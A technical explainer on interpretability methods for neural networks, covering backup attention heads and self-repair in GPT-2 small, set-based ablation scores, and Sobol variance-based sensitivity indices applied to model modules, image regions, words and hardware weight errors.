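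Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much of the name movers' influence the backups hide. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also clamping the backups at their clean outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers therefore lowers it by about 0.85 when the backups can't respond, three times the 0.28 measured by ordinary ablation. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

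### Finding backups once the main modules are known

A dormant backup and an irrelevant head can look the same in the intact network, since ablating either changes nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head twice, with and without the main modules:

1. Run the prompt unchanged and save the logits.
2. Ablate the main modules, here the three name movers, and save the logits again.
3. Ablate one other head alone and measure how far the logits move from those in step 1.
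4. Ablate the same head together with the main modules and measure how far the logits move from those in step 2.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 3 from the size of the change in step 4, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other head.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the model's clean probabilities, so the experimenter doesn't have to specify the right answer. Steps 1 and 2 happen once per prompt, so testing the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small takes 284 passes.

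On this score, a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The figure is 67% for the best score that uses only the intact network, and guessing would give 50%. When Gong and colleagues instead ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which suggests that the backups respond to losing the name movers rather than to damage in general.

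The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The score agreed with a direct measurement of repair in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of heads, but the mean rank correlation was only 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). Someone must also name the main modules before the method can be used.

It measures only the size of the change, so it doesn't show whether a head helps or harms the right answer. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues kept the sign by measuring the effect of single heads on the logit difference before and after ablating the name movers. They took replacement values from prompts with unrelated names.

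| Head | Earlier label | Effect, name movers intact | Effect, name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | Backup | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.7 | Pushes towards the wrong name | −1.25 | 0.27 |

Head 10.2 behaves as expected of a backup, and the other two switch from harming the right answer to helping it. Three other heads that *Interpretability in the Wild* labels as backups, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, changed by at most 0.02. This may be because the earlier study chose backups by their direct effect *after* ablation, whether or not that effect had grown.

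Interactions between large groups can be stronger still. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but they favour the wrong name and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. The interaction between the two groups is therefore −1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52. An experimenter who only ablated all the heads together would underestimate how much the circuit matters.

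### A switch or a standing response

Words like "backup" and "repair" suggest that a module stays idle until another one fails. But it may respond to the other module all the time, and an ablation merely makes this visible. In the opening example, $B = 1 - A$, so B is 0.5 when A is 0.5. A switch might instead keep B at 0 until A falls below 0.2 and then set it to 1. Both rules give B = 0 when A is 1 and B = 1 when A is 0, so the clean run and one ablation can't distinguish them.

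Ahmad and colleagues call Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda's 2024 paper, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, the most systematic study of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda attributed self-repair partly to the final rescaling of the residual stream and partly to late MLP neurons that normally counteract an earlier head but do so less when that head is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

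Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have a single explanation, which is a fixed response already present in the unaltered model. They tested this on their four true-or-false models by setting the core, the one or two neurons that contribute most to the verdict, to a range of doses (+1 is clean, 0 the midpoint and −1 contrasting). At each dose, they measured what a later neuron contributes by nesting one intervention inside another:

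1. Clamp the core at the chosen dose while the model judges a statement. Record the margin, which is the mean logit of the right verdict minus that of the wrong one.
2. Apply the same dose while the model judges the partner statement, and save the later neuron's activation.
3. Run the original statement again with the core clamped as in step 1, and set the later neuron to the saved activation. Record the margin.
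4. Subtract the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 1. The result is the later neuron's contribution at that dose, and it is positive if the neuron supports the right verdict.

The core has the same value in steps 1 and 3, so its own effect on the margin cancels. Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution changes with the dose $\lambda$ along a nearly straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

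Here $E_r(\lambda)$ is the contribution of neuron $r$, and $\text{own}_r$ is its value at the midpoint, where the core doesn't distinguish the two statements. The slope $\gamma_r$ gives the neuron's response to the core. They call this an affine law, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero. Neurons with a negative slope are counterweights, which oppose the core's signal, and those with a positive slope are relays, which pass it on.

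A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B shows how a counterweight can look like a backup. In the clean model, its contribution (summed over true and false statements) is −2.1, which works against the correct verdict. When the experimenters swap the core to its contrasting value, the contribution becomes +1.1. A straight line between these two results has a slope of −1.6 and passes through −0.5 at the midpoint. On this account, the neuron does nothing new after the swap, because its opposition to the core's signal simply weakens as that signal weakens. The two results alone might suggest instead that the neuron had started acting as a backup.

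Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 such directions downstream of the core, mostly single neurons, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Most of the directions therefore respond to the core, but the response may not be linear, because a curved response could also give a nonzero slope.

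To test whether the responses were straight, they fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the experiment at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the range of the response, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Allowing the lines to curve changed the slopes by less than their standard errors. However, true and false statements needed separate values of $\text{own}_r$, and without them the law failed on one of the four models. The line also soon fails at doses beyond −1. In the Gemma example, the contribution is 3.3 at a dose of −3 and 3.9 at −7, whereas the line predicts 4.3 and 10.8.

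The law also has some support outside this task. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention can reach follow it, and all seven are counterweights. But the main experiments all measure a verdict at a single token, so they don't show whether the law holds when a model writes longer text. They also use neurons selected for recognisable vocabulary, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical. In models with two core neurons, intervening on both at low doses moved the later neurons by more than the sum of the separate responses, so a line for one core neuron doesn't always describe the full response.

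The two views are less opposed than they seem, because a shared straight-line response describes how contributions change, and several mechanisms could produce it. Some of the noise in earlier studies may also come from the ablations, since the strength of the usual ablations varies between pairs of prompts.

The newer results suggest that rescaling plays a smaller part than one might expect. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, the backups in GPT-2 small kept about 80% of their growth. Both results come from narrow tasks, whereas Rushing and Nanda drew their replacement values from a broad range of text.

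### Averaging over sets and witnesses

Clamping the backups reveals the effect of the name movers, but an experimenter rarely knows in advance which modules are backups. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore average over many choices of clamped modules. They call a clamped module a witness, a term from the philosophical theory of what caused a particular event. The resulting quantity is the witness-integrated set effect, or WISE, and one can estimate its noising version as follows:

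1. Draw a set M of modules at random from the candidates.
2. Draw a set W of witnesses from the modules downstream of M.
3. Run the clean prompt with M set to its values from the contrasting prompt and W clamped at its clean values. Let all other modules recompute.
4. Subtract the resulting output measure from that of the clean run.
5. Repeat with other sets and other pairs of prompts, and average the results.

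With $x$ as the clean input and $x'$ as the contrasting one, this gives

$$\text{WISE} = E_{M,W}\big[\,Y(x, M(x), W(x)) - Y(x, M(x'), W(x))\,\big]$$

To score a module, the experimenter takes the average effect of the sets that contain it and subtracts the average effect of the sets that don't. The experimenter compares only sets of the same size, because larger sets usually have larger effects whichever modules they contain.

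In the opening example, suppose the experimenter draws one module at a time and clamps B in half of the runs that ablate A. Ablating A has an effect of 0 without the clamp and 1 with it, or 0.5 on average. Ablating B has no effect, and A can't be its witness because A comes earlier. The scores are 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for A and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for B. A correctly ranks first, but B's negative score doesn't mean that B is harmful, so the scores are useful for ranking modules but not for measuring the size of their effects.

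In GPT-2 small, witnesses reversed the order of the name movers and their backups:

| Group of heads | Noising effect alone | Effect averaged over witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The reversal agrees with the roles that earlier researchers gave the two groups. The 0.14 is still correct as the effect of patching only the name movers. The 1.16 is an average over runs with different clamps, so it depends on how the experimenter draws the witnesses. Witnesses also can't reveal modules that are both active and redundant, as in the OR gate. Drawing sets of modules solves that problem, because some sets contain both modules.

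Estimating every score by sampling takes too many runs on a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues developed a faster method called JuntaLearner. It gives each head an adjustable number that controls how often the head appears in a sampled set. After each batch of sets, gradient-based training raises the number for each head that makes the measured effect larger. The sets start large, to find effects that appear only when several heads change together, and then shrink, to tell apart the contributions of heads within a set that has a large effect. On GPT-2 small, the set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1. JuntaLearner then ranks the heads using the gradients recorded during training.

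The compute needed depends on the number of training steps, not the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. On the two smaller models, training was 2 to 8 times slower than patching.

The benchmark covered three models and five tasks. It measured how much of the behaviour disappears when the top-ranked heads are patched, how much remains when all the others are patched, and how much of the damage is specific to the task. The scores give extra weight to small circuits, and higher scores are better.

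| Method | Behaviour removed | Behaviour kept | Task-specific damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was barely better than ordinary noising overall, although it did better on the largest model. The top row makes the method look better than it is, because it reports the best of 24 to 76 settings for each combination of model and task. JuntaLearner also beat several faster approximations, most clearly on task-specific damage.

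These results give little support for clamping witnesses, since all three of the single settings clamp none. Clamping every eligible witness lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made the damage more specific to the task but worsened the other two scores. This may be partly because the benchmark lets all unpatched heads recompute, so it favours rankings based on total effects. Training on sets of shrinking size improved all three scores on every model compared with training on single heads.

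### How many modules to ablate together

Ablating one module is enough to support a claim about that ablation, such as "removing this head from the intact model lowers the logit difference by 0.3". Ablating modules one at a time is also enough to predict the effect of removing several together, provided their effects are additive. One can check this by ablating the whole group together and comparing the result with the sum of the single effects, which takes one extra pass per prompt.

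Effects are sometimes close to additive. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", where the first sentence makes a model more likely to answer "Tokyo". They sorted the heads that cause this in Llama-3.1-8B into three non-overlapping groups. One group matters for all kinds of relation, one for a family of similar relations, and one for a single relation such as capital cities.

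They ablated these groups in different combinations and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose relative to the distracting answer's. A model that adds the three groups' effects estimates them at 2.94, 1.01 and 1.16, and explains 57.2% of the variance in the results. Including every interaction between the groups raises this only to 57.8%, so interactions account for little of the remaining variance, which presumably reflects differences between prompts and relations. Three measurements would predict the average effect of combining these groups almost as well as testing every combination.

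The heads within a group may still interact. Ablating the 20 top-ranked heads from the search across all relations recovered 21% of the performance lost to the distraction, while ablating the top 40 recovered 72%. If the effects were additive, the second 20 heads would contribute more than twice as much as the first 20, despite ranking lower. Either the ranking is poor or the heads have more effect together than separately.

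Pairwise ablation is useful for testing a specific suspicion, such as that one head replaces another. It takes four runs per prompt: the clean run, each module ablated alone, and both ablated together. If the interaction is positive, clamping the suspected backup at its clean value distinguishes preemption from ordinary redundancy. Testing all pairs is feasible in a small model, but the compute required grows quickly with the number of modules. The 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, form 523,776 pairs.

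Experimenters need to ablate larger sets when three or more modules can replace one another, or when the claim is about a whole circuit. If the main modules are known, ablating them first and then testing the others one at a time takes only about twice as much compute as an ordinary sweep. The resulting change in a module's effect includes all its interactions with the ablated set, so the experimenter doesn't have to measure them separately. But a total of zero doesn't prove that there are no interactions. If module C replaces A and depends on B, its interactions might be +1 with A and −1 with B, and ablating A and B together would leave C's effect unchanged.

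A researcher who doesn't know which modules might back each other up or interact can vary every module at random and estimate each one's total Sobol index. This index adds the share of the output's variance due to the module alone to the shares due to its interactions with other modules, whether in pairs or larger groups.

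## Computing Sobol indices for modules

To calculate a total Sobol index, one has to divide the output's variance between single modules, pairs and larger groups. The division works only if the modules vary independently. In ordinary runs they don't, because they all depend on the same input, so the experimenter has to vary them at random. (Sobol-style scores from naturally occurring activations raise problems of their own.)

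### Splitting the variance

Suppose $d$ independent random factors $X_1, \dots, X_d$ determine the output measure $Y$. One can build up $Y$ from its mean by adding what each factor explains alone, then what each pair explains beyond its two members, and so on:

$$Y = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(X_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(X_i, X_j) + \dots + f_{1 \dots d}(X_1, \dots, X_d)$$

$$f_0 = E[Y], \qquad f_i = E[Y \mid X_i] - f_0, \qquad f_{ij} = E[Y \mid X_i, X_j] - f_i - f_j - f_0$$

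Every term except $f_0$ averages to zero over any one of its own factors. Any two different terms also differ in at least one factor. Because the factors are independent, averaging the product of the two terms over that factor gives zero. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots + V_{1 \dots d}$$

The first-order index of factor $i$ is the share of its own term, and its total index is the combined share of all terms that contain it. Writing $X_{\sim i}$ for all the factors except $X_i$,

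$$S_i = \frac{V_i}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{Ti} = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The last expression works because, once all the other factors are fixed, any remaining variance must come from terms containing $X_i$. It gives the total index without calculating the $2^d$ separate terms. The total index is never smaller than the first-order index, and the difference between them is the share of variance due to interactions between $X_i$ and other factors.

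### A worked example

Let $Y = A + BC$, where A, B and C are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A and the product $BC$ each contribute a variance of 1, so the total variance is 2. Knowing B alone doesn't change the expected output, because C has mean 0, and the same holds for C with the roles reversed. The individual terms for B and C are therefore zero, and the variance from $BC$ belongs to their joint term.

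| Factor | First-order index | Total index | Mean effect of clamping at 0 | Mean squared effect of clamping at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

B influences the output even though its first-order index is zero. Raising B by 1 raises the output by 2 when C is 2 and lowers it by 2 when C is −2. Fixing B at 0 cuts the output's variance from 2 to 1, while fixing it at 2 raises the variance to 5. The first-order index is zero because the variance with B fixed, averaged over all values of B, is still 2.

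The total index shows that half of the variance involves B, but not which other factor B interacts with. That requires the index of the pair, $V_{BC}/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, which is 0.5. The total indices sum to 1.5 because the interaction term is included in both B's index and C's, so they don't divide credit among the factors. Like other shares of variance, neither index has a sign.

The mean effect of clamping is zero for every factor, even A, because positive and negative effects cancel. An experimenter who reported only this mean would wrongly conclude that no factor influences the output. The total index is a better guide to whether one can safely ignore a module, because it is near zero only if the module has little effect in every combination the experiment samples.

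### Putting a gate on each module

To make modules vary independently, the experimenter gives each one a gate, a random number $g_i$ between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean activation $h_i$ with a baseline value $b_i$:

$$h_i^{gated} = g_i h_i + (1 - g_i)\, b_i$$

Each module has a gate, a single number that scales its entire activation vector. When the gate is 1, the module is unchanged, and when it is 0, the module has its baseline value, such as zero or its dataset mean. The gates are the factors $X_i$. Because each module needs only one gate, the method works for a whole layer as well as for a single neuron.

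The experimenter must also choose whether $h_i$ is the value saved from the clean run or the value the module computes in the current run. With saved values, a gated module no longer responds to earlier modules, so each module's index includes only the influence that doesn't pass through other gated modules, much like a direct effect. With recomputed values, indirect effects remain and backup modules can respond.

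The table shows how much this matters for two modules with uniformly distributed gates and a baseline of 0. At intermediate values, OR outputs the larger of the two activations and AND outputs the smaller. In the clean run, both modules are 1 for OR and AND, while in the backup network A is 1 and B is 0.

| Network | A: first-order / total | B: first-order / total |
|---|---|---|
| OR, max(A, B) | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.60 |
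| AND, min(A, B) | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.60 |
| A + B with B = 1 − A, recomputed | 0.43 / 0.57 | 0.43 / 0.57 |
| A + B with B = 1 − A, saved | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 / 0 |

Ablating either module of the OR gate alone doesn't change the clean output, but both modules have a total index of 0.6. The experiment detects their influence because it often lowers both modules' gates at once. The AND gate has the same indices, so a gap between a module's first-order and total indices shows that it interacts with other modules, but not whether they are redundant or synergistic. Ablating the modules separately and together would distinguish these cases. The last two rows describe the same network, but the backup is visible only when it can respond.

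### The procedure

The standard design needs two random matrices and one modified copy for each module:

1. Choose the prompt, the $d$ modules, their baselines and the output measure. Run the prompt unchanged and save the activations.
2. Draw $N$ rows of $2d$ independent gate values. The first $d$ columns form the matrix $P$, and the other $d$ columns form $Q$.
3. For each module $i$, copy $P$ and replace column $i$ with column $i$ of $Q$. Call the result $P^{(i)}$.
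4. Run the network once for every row of every matrix, with that row's numbers as the gates, and record the output measure.
5. Calculate $\hat{V}$, the variance of the outputs from $P$, and then apply the Jansen estimators (named after Michiel Jansen):

$$\hat{S}_i = 1 - \frac{1}{2N\hat{V}} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \big(f(Q_j) - f(P^{(i)}_j)\big)^2, \qquad \hat{S}_{Ti} = \frac{1}{2N\hat{V}} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \big(f(P_j) - f(P^{(i)}_j)\big)^2$$

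Here $f(P_j)$ is the output measure with the gates set to row $j$ of $P$. Corresponding rows of $P$ and $P^{(i)}$ differ only in gate $i$, so any change in the output comes from resetting that gate. The 2 appears because the mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. Corresponding rows of $Q$ and $P^{(i)}$ share only gate $i$, so the differences between their outputs measure the variance that remains when that gate is fixed.

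The following example estimates the indices of B in $Y = A + BC$ from four rows. Each factor is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so each has mean 0 and variance 1.

| Row | $P$: A, B, C | Output | $Q$: A, B, C | Output | $P$ with B from $Q$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | −1, −1, 1 | −2 | 1, −1, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, −1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1, −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1, −1, −1 | 0 | −1, 1, −1 | −2 | −1, 1, −1 | −2 |
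| 4 | −1, 1, −1 | −2 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | −1, 1, −1 | −2 |

The outputs from $P$ have a sample variance of 8/3. Swapping B changes the output by 2 in rows 1 and 3, so the squared changes sum to 8 and the total index is (8/8)/(8/3) = 0.375. The squared differences between $Q$ and the swapped matrix sum to 24, so the first-order index is 1 − (24/8)/(8/3) = −0.125. The true values are 0.5 and 0. No share of variance can be negative, but with so few rows the estimate can be. (Confidence intervals for the indices show how far to trust them.)

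Evaluating the two matrices and the $d$ copies takes $N(d + 2)$ passes, where $N$ is the number of rows and $d$ the number of factors. With 32 rows, 121 factors require 32 × 123 = 3,936 passes. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small require 4,672 passes per prompt, compared with 146 for ordinary patching. Swapping all of a layer's columns together gives one index per layer and takes only 448 passes, but it can't show which heads in the layer are responsible.

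To combine prompts, one can average the sums of squares and the variances separately, then divide the first average by the second. Averaging the indices would give too much weight to prompts on which the gates hardly change the output.

### Choosing an estimator and a sampling scheme

Several formulas estimate the same index, and their accuracy differs greatly. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) tested eight of them in about 18,000 simulations in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*. Each simulation used a randomly built function with 3 to 100 inputs and allowed roughly 10 to 1,000 runs of it. The researchers also varied the inputs' distributions and the sampling method, because the results of earlier comparisons had depended heavily on such choices.

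The median correlation between the estimated and true rankings of the inputs was about 0.9 for Jansen's formula and three others, about 0.35 for another three, and about 0.2 for the worst. The weak formulas often returned total indices below 0 or above 1, and sometimes reversed the ranking. Jansen's estimate of the total index can't be negative, because it is a sum of squares, but noise can still push it above 1.

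In tests by Puy and colleagues, Jansen's formula ranked the inputs well even with 2 to 20 runs per input, and almost perfectly from about 40 to 60. A design with 32 rows has about 33 runs per module, so it should be enough to rank the modules. This may be too optimistic, because they calculated the "true" indices with Jansen's own formula on a larger sample, and their functions had interactions between at most three inputs, whereas many modules in a network may interact at once.

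Jansen's formula may not be the best one for the first-order index. The sensitivity analysis package *sensobol* (2021) uses Jansen's formula for the total index but one by Andrea Saltelli for the first-order index, and cites work by Saltelli and colleagues for this as best practice. In the notation above, Saltelli's formula averages $f(Q_j)\,(f(P^{(i)}_j) - f(P_j))$ and divides by the variance. According to *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020), it is accurate for small indices. For example, if a module has no influence, swapping its gate leaves every output unchanged, so Saltelli's estimate is exactly zero, while Jansen's first-order estimate still contains noise from the other gates. According to the same paper, these estimators can give a first-order estimate larger than the total estimate, which is impossible for the true values.

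Jansen's estimators are still used in other fields. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) uses them for their numerical stability and low variance in strongly nonlinear models. Its formulas reverse the roles of the two base matrices, so anyone copying a formula should check which matrix received the swapped column. Under either convention, the total index comes from the pair of runs that differ in only one factor.

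The other choice is how to draw the gates. Quasi-random sequences, including one that Sobol′ devised, spread points more evenly than ordinary random numbers. In simulations by Puy and colleagues, these sequences improved the estimated values for every formula but one. Puy and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that ordinary random numbers may work better when interactions among many factors matter, so it is worth checking a surprising result with both.

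Adding base matrices is another way to get more from each run. *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (2017) extends the design to any number of them, but Puy and colleagues report that using more than three has proved inefficient.

### Why the index is causal, and what it depends on

A random number generator sets the gates, so nothing in the network can affect them. If the experimenter swaps one gate's value and keeps the others fixed, any change in the output is caused by that gate. The total index is half the mean square of these changes, divided by the variance of the output. A module that doesn't affect the output therefore has a total index of zero, even if its activations predict the output well.

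The variance in the formula is the variance that the experimenter creates by moving the gates, not the variance of the output over ordinary prompts. The indices therefore depend on how the gates vary and on the baseline. Suppose A, B and C are all 1 in the clean run of the network $Y = A + BC$:

| Gate values | Baseline | A: first-order and total | B or C: first-order | B or C: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
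| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | −1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | −1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last row reproduces the worked example because its gates set each module to 1 or −1. With a baseline of 0, B and C have first-order indices above zero, because opening either gate then raises the output on average. The total index of B ranges from 0.21 to 0.50 even though the network is the same in every row.

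### Image regions and words

This method comes from Fel and colleagues' experiments on image regions. They used quasi-random gate values, an 11 by 11 grid and 32 rows, hence the 121 factors and 3,936 passes in the calculation above. They ranked the regions by Jansen's estimate of the total index.

The deletion test checks a ranking by replacing pixels with grey in order of importance and recording how quickly the classifier's score for the class falls. A lower deletion score means a faster fall. The Sobol method was compared with RISE, which averages random on-or-off masks weighted by the classifier's score, and with integrated gradients, which requires the network's gradients. The deletion scores are averages over 2,000 ImageNet images.

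| Ranking method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Signed Sobol index | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Covering one region at a time | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

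The total index did better than RISE on all four classifiers with about half as many passes, but integrated gradients did better than the total index on three of them. Ranking by the first-order index gave 0.170 on ResNet50V2, so including interactions improved the ranking considerably. Covering one region at a time did worse than even random order, perhaps partly because random order scatters grey pixels over the whole image, which can disrupt a classifier's output more than removing one unimportant patch.

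Fel and colleagues also measured how quickly the rankings settle. Using 500 images and a 7 by 7 grid, they compared each method's ranking with its own ranking after 10,000 passes. The correlation was 0.8 for the Sobol method and 0.65 for RISE after 1,000 passes, and 0.97 and 0.73 after 7,000. The Sobol ranking is therefore more stable, but it could still be wrong, which the deletion test checks separately. On ResNet50V2, the deletion score was 0.151 with only 492 passes, or four rows, compared with 0.121 for the full design.

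The signed variant multiplies the total index by the sign of the effect of covering that region alone. It is meant for images with several objects, where a region may matter because it supports a different class. In a test of whether the top-scoring pixel lay on the right object, the signed version did better in three of four comparisons on such images. On ImageNet, where most images show one object, it did worse on every classifier. The signed variant can also miss redundant modules. Ablating one module of an OR gate has no effect, so its signed index is zero even though its total index is 0.6. In a real network the effect would rarely be exactly zero, but its sign could be mostly noise.

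The method did less well on text. A word can't be half present, so Fel and colleagues kept a word if its random number was above 0.5 and removed it otherwise. They ranked the words in 1,000 film reviews, deleted up to 20 words from each in order of importance, and measured how far the classifier's score fell. On the language model BERT, the total index scored 0.662 (lower is better), the signed version 0.598, and removing one word at a time 0.531.

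Fel and colleagues attribute this to the masks, which removed half of the words on average, often including the ones the verdict depended on. When they lowered the threshold to 0.05, which removed about one word in 20, the score improved to 0.527.

The same problem is likely with modules. If 144 heads all have uniform gates, almost no sampled run resembles the clean run, so the indices describe a heavily damaged network. Keeping most gates near 1 makes the indices more relevant but harder to estimate. If each head is off in one run out of 20, two heads that compensate for each other are off together in only one run out of 400, and a design with 32 rows could easily include no such run. Puy and colleagues also found that even the best estimators lost accuracy when the factors had strongly skewed distributions, as gates that are usually near 1 do.

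A good deletion score doesn't guarantee that a ranking will help anyone understand a model. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that attribution methods helped real users identify biases in simple cases but were ineffective in complex ones.

### Concepts and neurons inside a network

In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) moved the gates from the input to a late layer of RoBERTa, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They approximated the layer's activations as sums of a few directions, or concepts, with non-negative coefficients. They then multiplied each concept's coefficient by a random gate, rebuilt the activations, recomputed the rest of the network and estimated each concept's total index with Jansen's formula.

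This method intervenes inside the network and takes little compute. With 20 concepts and 32 rows, it would take 704 runs, each through only the layers after the gates. Removing concepts from highest to lowest Sobol index lowered the classifier's score faster than removing them in random order, and much faster than in reverse order. This supports the ranking, but the test removes concepts in much the same way as the gates do, so it doesn't show that other interventions would give the same order. The rebuilt activation also omits whatever the concepts fail to capture, so an important signal there would receive no score.

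Sobol indices can also measure how strongly changes to the input affect a neuron. In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) altered images in several ways at once, for example by blurring them, erasing a rectangle or changing the colours. They treated the settings of these alterations as the factors and a neuron's activation as the output. In three image classifiers, many neurons responded strongly to the removal of colour. The first-order index of the image's class rose in deeper layers, as expected if those layers specialise in recognising objects.

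Comparing both indices showed that the order in which the researchers applied the alterations mattered mainly in combination with other factors, since its first-order index was low but its total index was high. None of these indices shows whether a neuron influences the classifier's answer. A neuron could be very sensitive to colour even if later layers don't use its output.

In a second design, Kharyuk and colleagues switched each alteration on or off at random. The strength of an alteration then depended on whether it was on, so the factors were no longer independent and the variance decomposition did not apply. They used Shapley values instead. A factor's Shapley value is the variance it adds, averaged over all orders of adding the factors. These values sum to the total variance even when the factors are dependent.

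### Estimating indices from runs one already has

The two-matrix design becomes impractical with thousands of factors, and it requires control over each one. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues faced both problems in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025). They studied networks on analog hardware, which stores each weight (a parameter that multiplies an activation) as an electrical conductance with a random error. They wanted to know which weights most need precise programming, but their simulator only produced networks with random errors in all the weights at once.

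Given-data estimation needs only a list of random factor values and the resulting outputs. For each factor, one sorts the runs into bins by that factor's value and calculates the variance of the output within each bin. If the factor matters on its own, fixing it to a narrow range should reduce the variance:

$$\hat{S}_i = 1 - \frac{1}{s^2} \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, s_k^2$$

where $s^2$ is the variance over all $N$ runs and $s_k^2$ is the variance over the $n_k$ runs in bin $k$. In the example $Y = A + BC$ with factors of 1 or −1, sorting by A leaves a variance of 1 in each bin, so its index is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Sorting by B leaves a variance of 2, so its index is 0.

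The same runs give estimates for every factor. Portone and colleagues used 50,000 simulated networks for a satellite image detector with 10,696 weights, whereas the two-matrix design would take 342,336 runs even with only 32 rows. Given-data methods for total indices need far more samples and are rarely practical, so the estimates cover only first-order effects and would miss B and C in the example entirely.

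Wide bins can bias the result. If the factor itself changes the output a lot within one bin, the formula wrongly attributes that change to other factors. Portone and colleagues tested a function that included the square of a normally distributed factor. With 50 bins of equal probability, the index was clearly too low even after 100,000 runs, because the outermost bins covered wide ranges in which the square changes quickly. Bins of equal width reduced the bias, since few runs fell in the outermost ones. Making all the bins narrower also reduces bias but adds noise, because each bin then contains fewer runs.

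Noise is a serious problem when most factors have little influence. In a test with 1,000 factors, the true first-order indices summed to 0.35. With 1,000 runs, after the researchers discarded the negative estimates, the rest summed to 4.37 because hundreds of small positive errors added up. They therefore use the negative estimates, which must be errors, to measure the noise. They mirror these around zero, calculate the standard deviation and discard every index below four times that value.

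In the satellite detector, this left 209 of the 10,696 weights, with indices that summed to 0.96. The ten largest summed to 0.52, and eight of those ten were in the network's first layer. With a cutoff of three standard deviations instead of four, the sum rose to 1.14. True first-order indices can't sum to more than 1, so some noise remained. Portone and colleagues hadn't yet checked the result directly by testing whether programming these 209 weights more precisely makes the output steadier.

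In a test with 750,000 simulated networks, 1,205 of an image classifier's 174,128 weights passed the cutoff, but their indices summed to only 0.28. Portone and colleagues think interactions probably account for much of the remaining 0.72. The discarded weights could also account for it, since they would need an average index of only about 0.000004, which is far too small to detect.

These indices have a causal interpretation because the hardware errors are random, even though nobody chose them individually. An experimenter can get the same causal interpretation for modules by drawing random gates for all of them and sorting the runs by each gate in turn. This makes it practical to estimate first-order indices for thousands of neurons, but a neuron that acts only in combination with others may still have a first-order index of zero.

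## Sobol-style scores from naturally occurring activations

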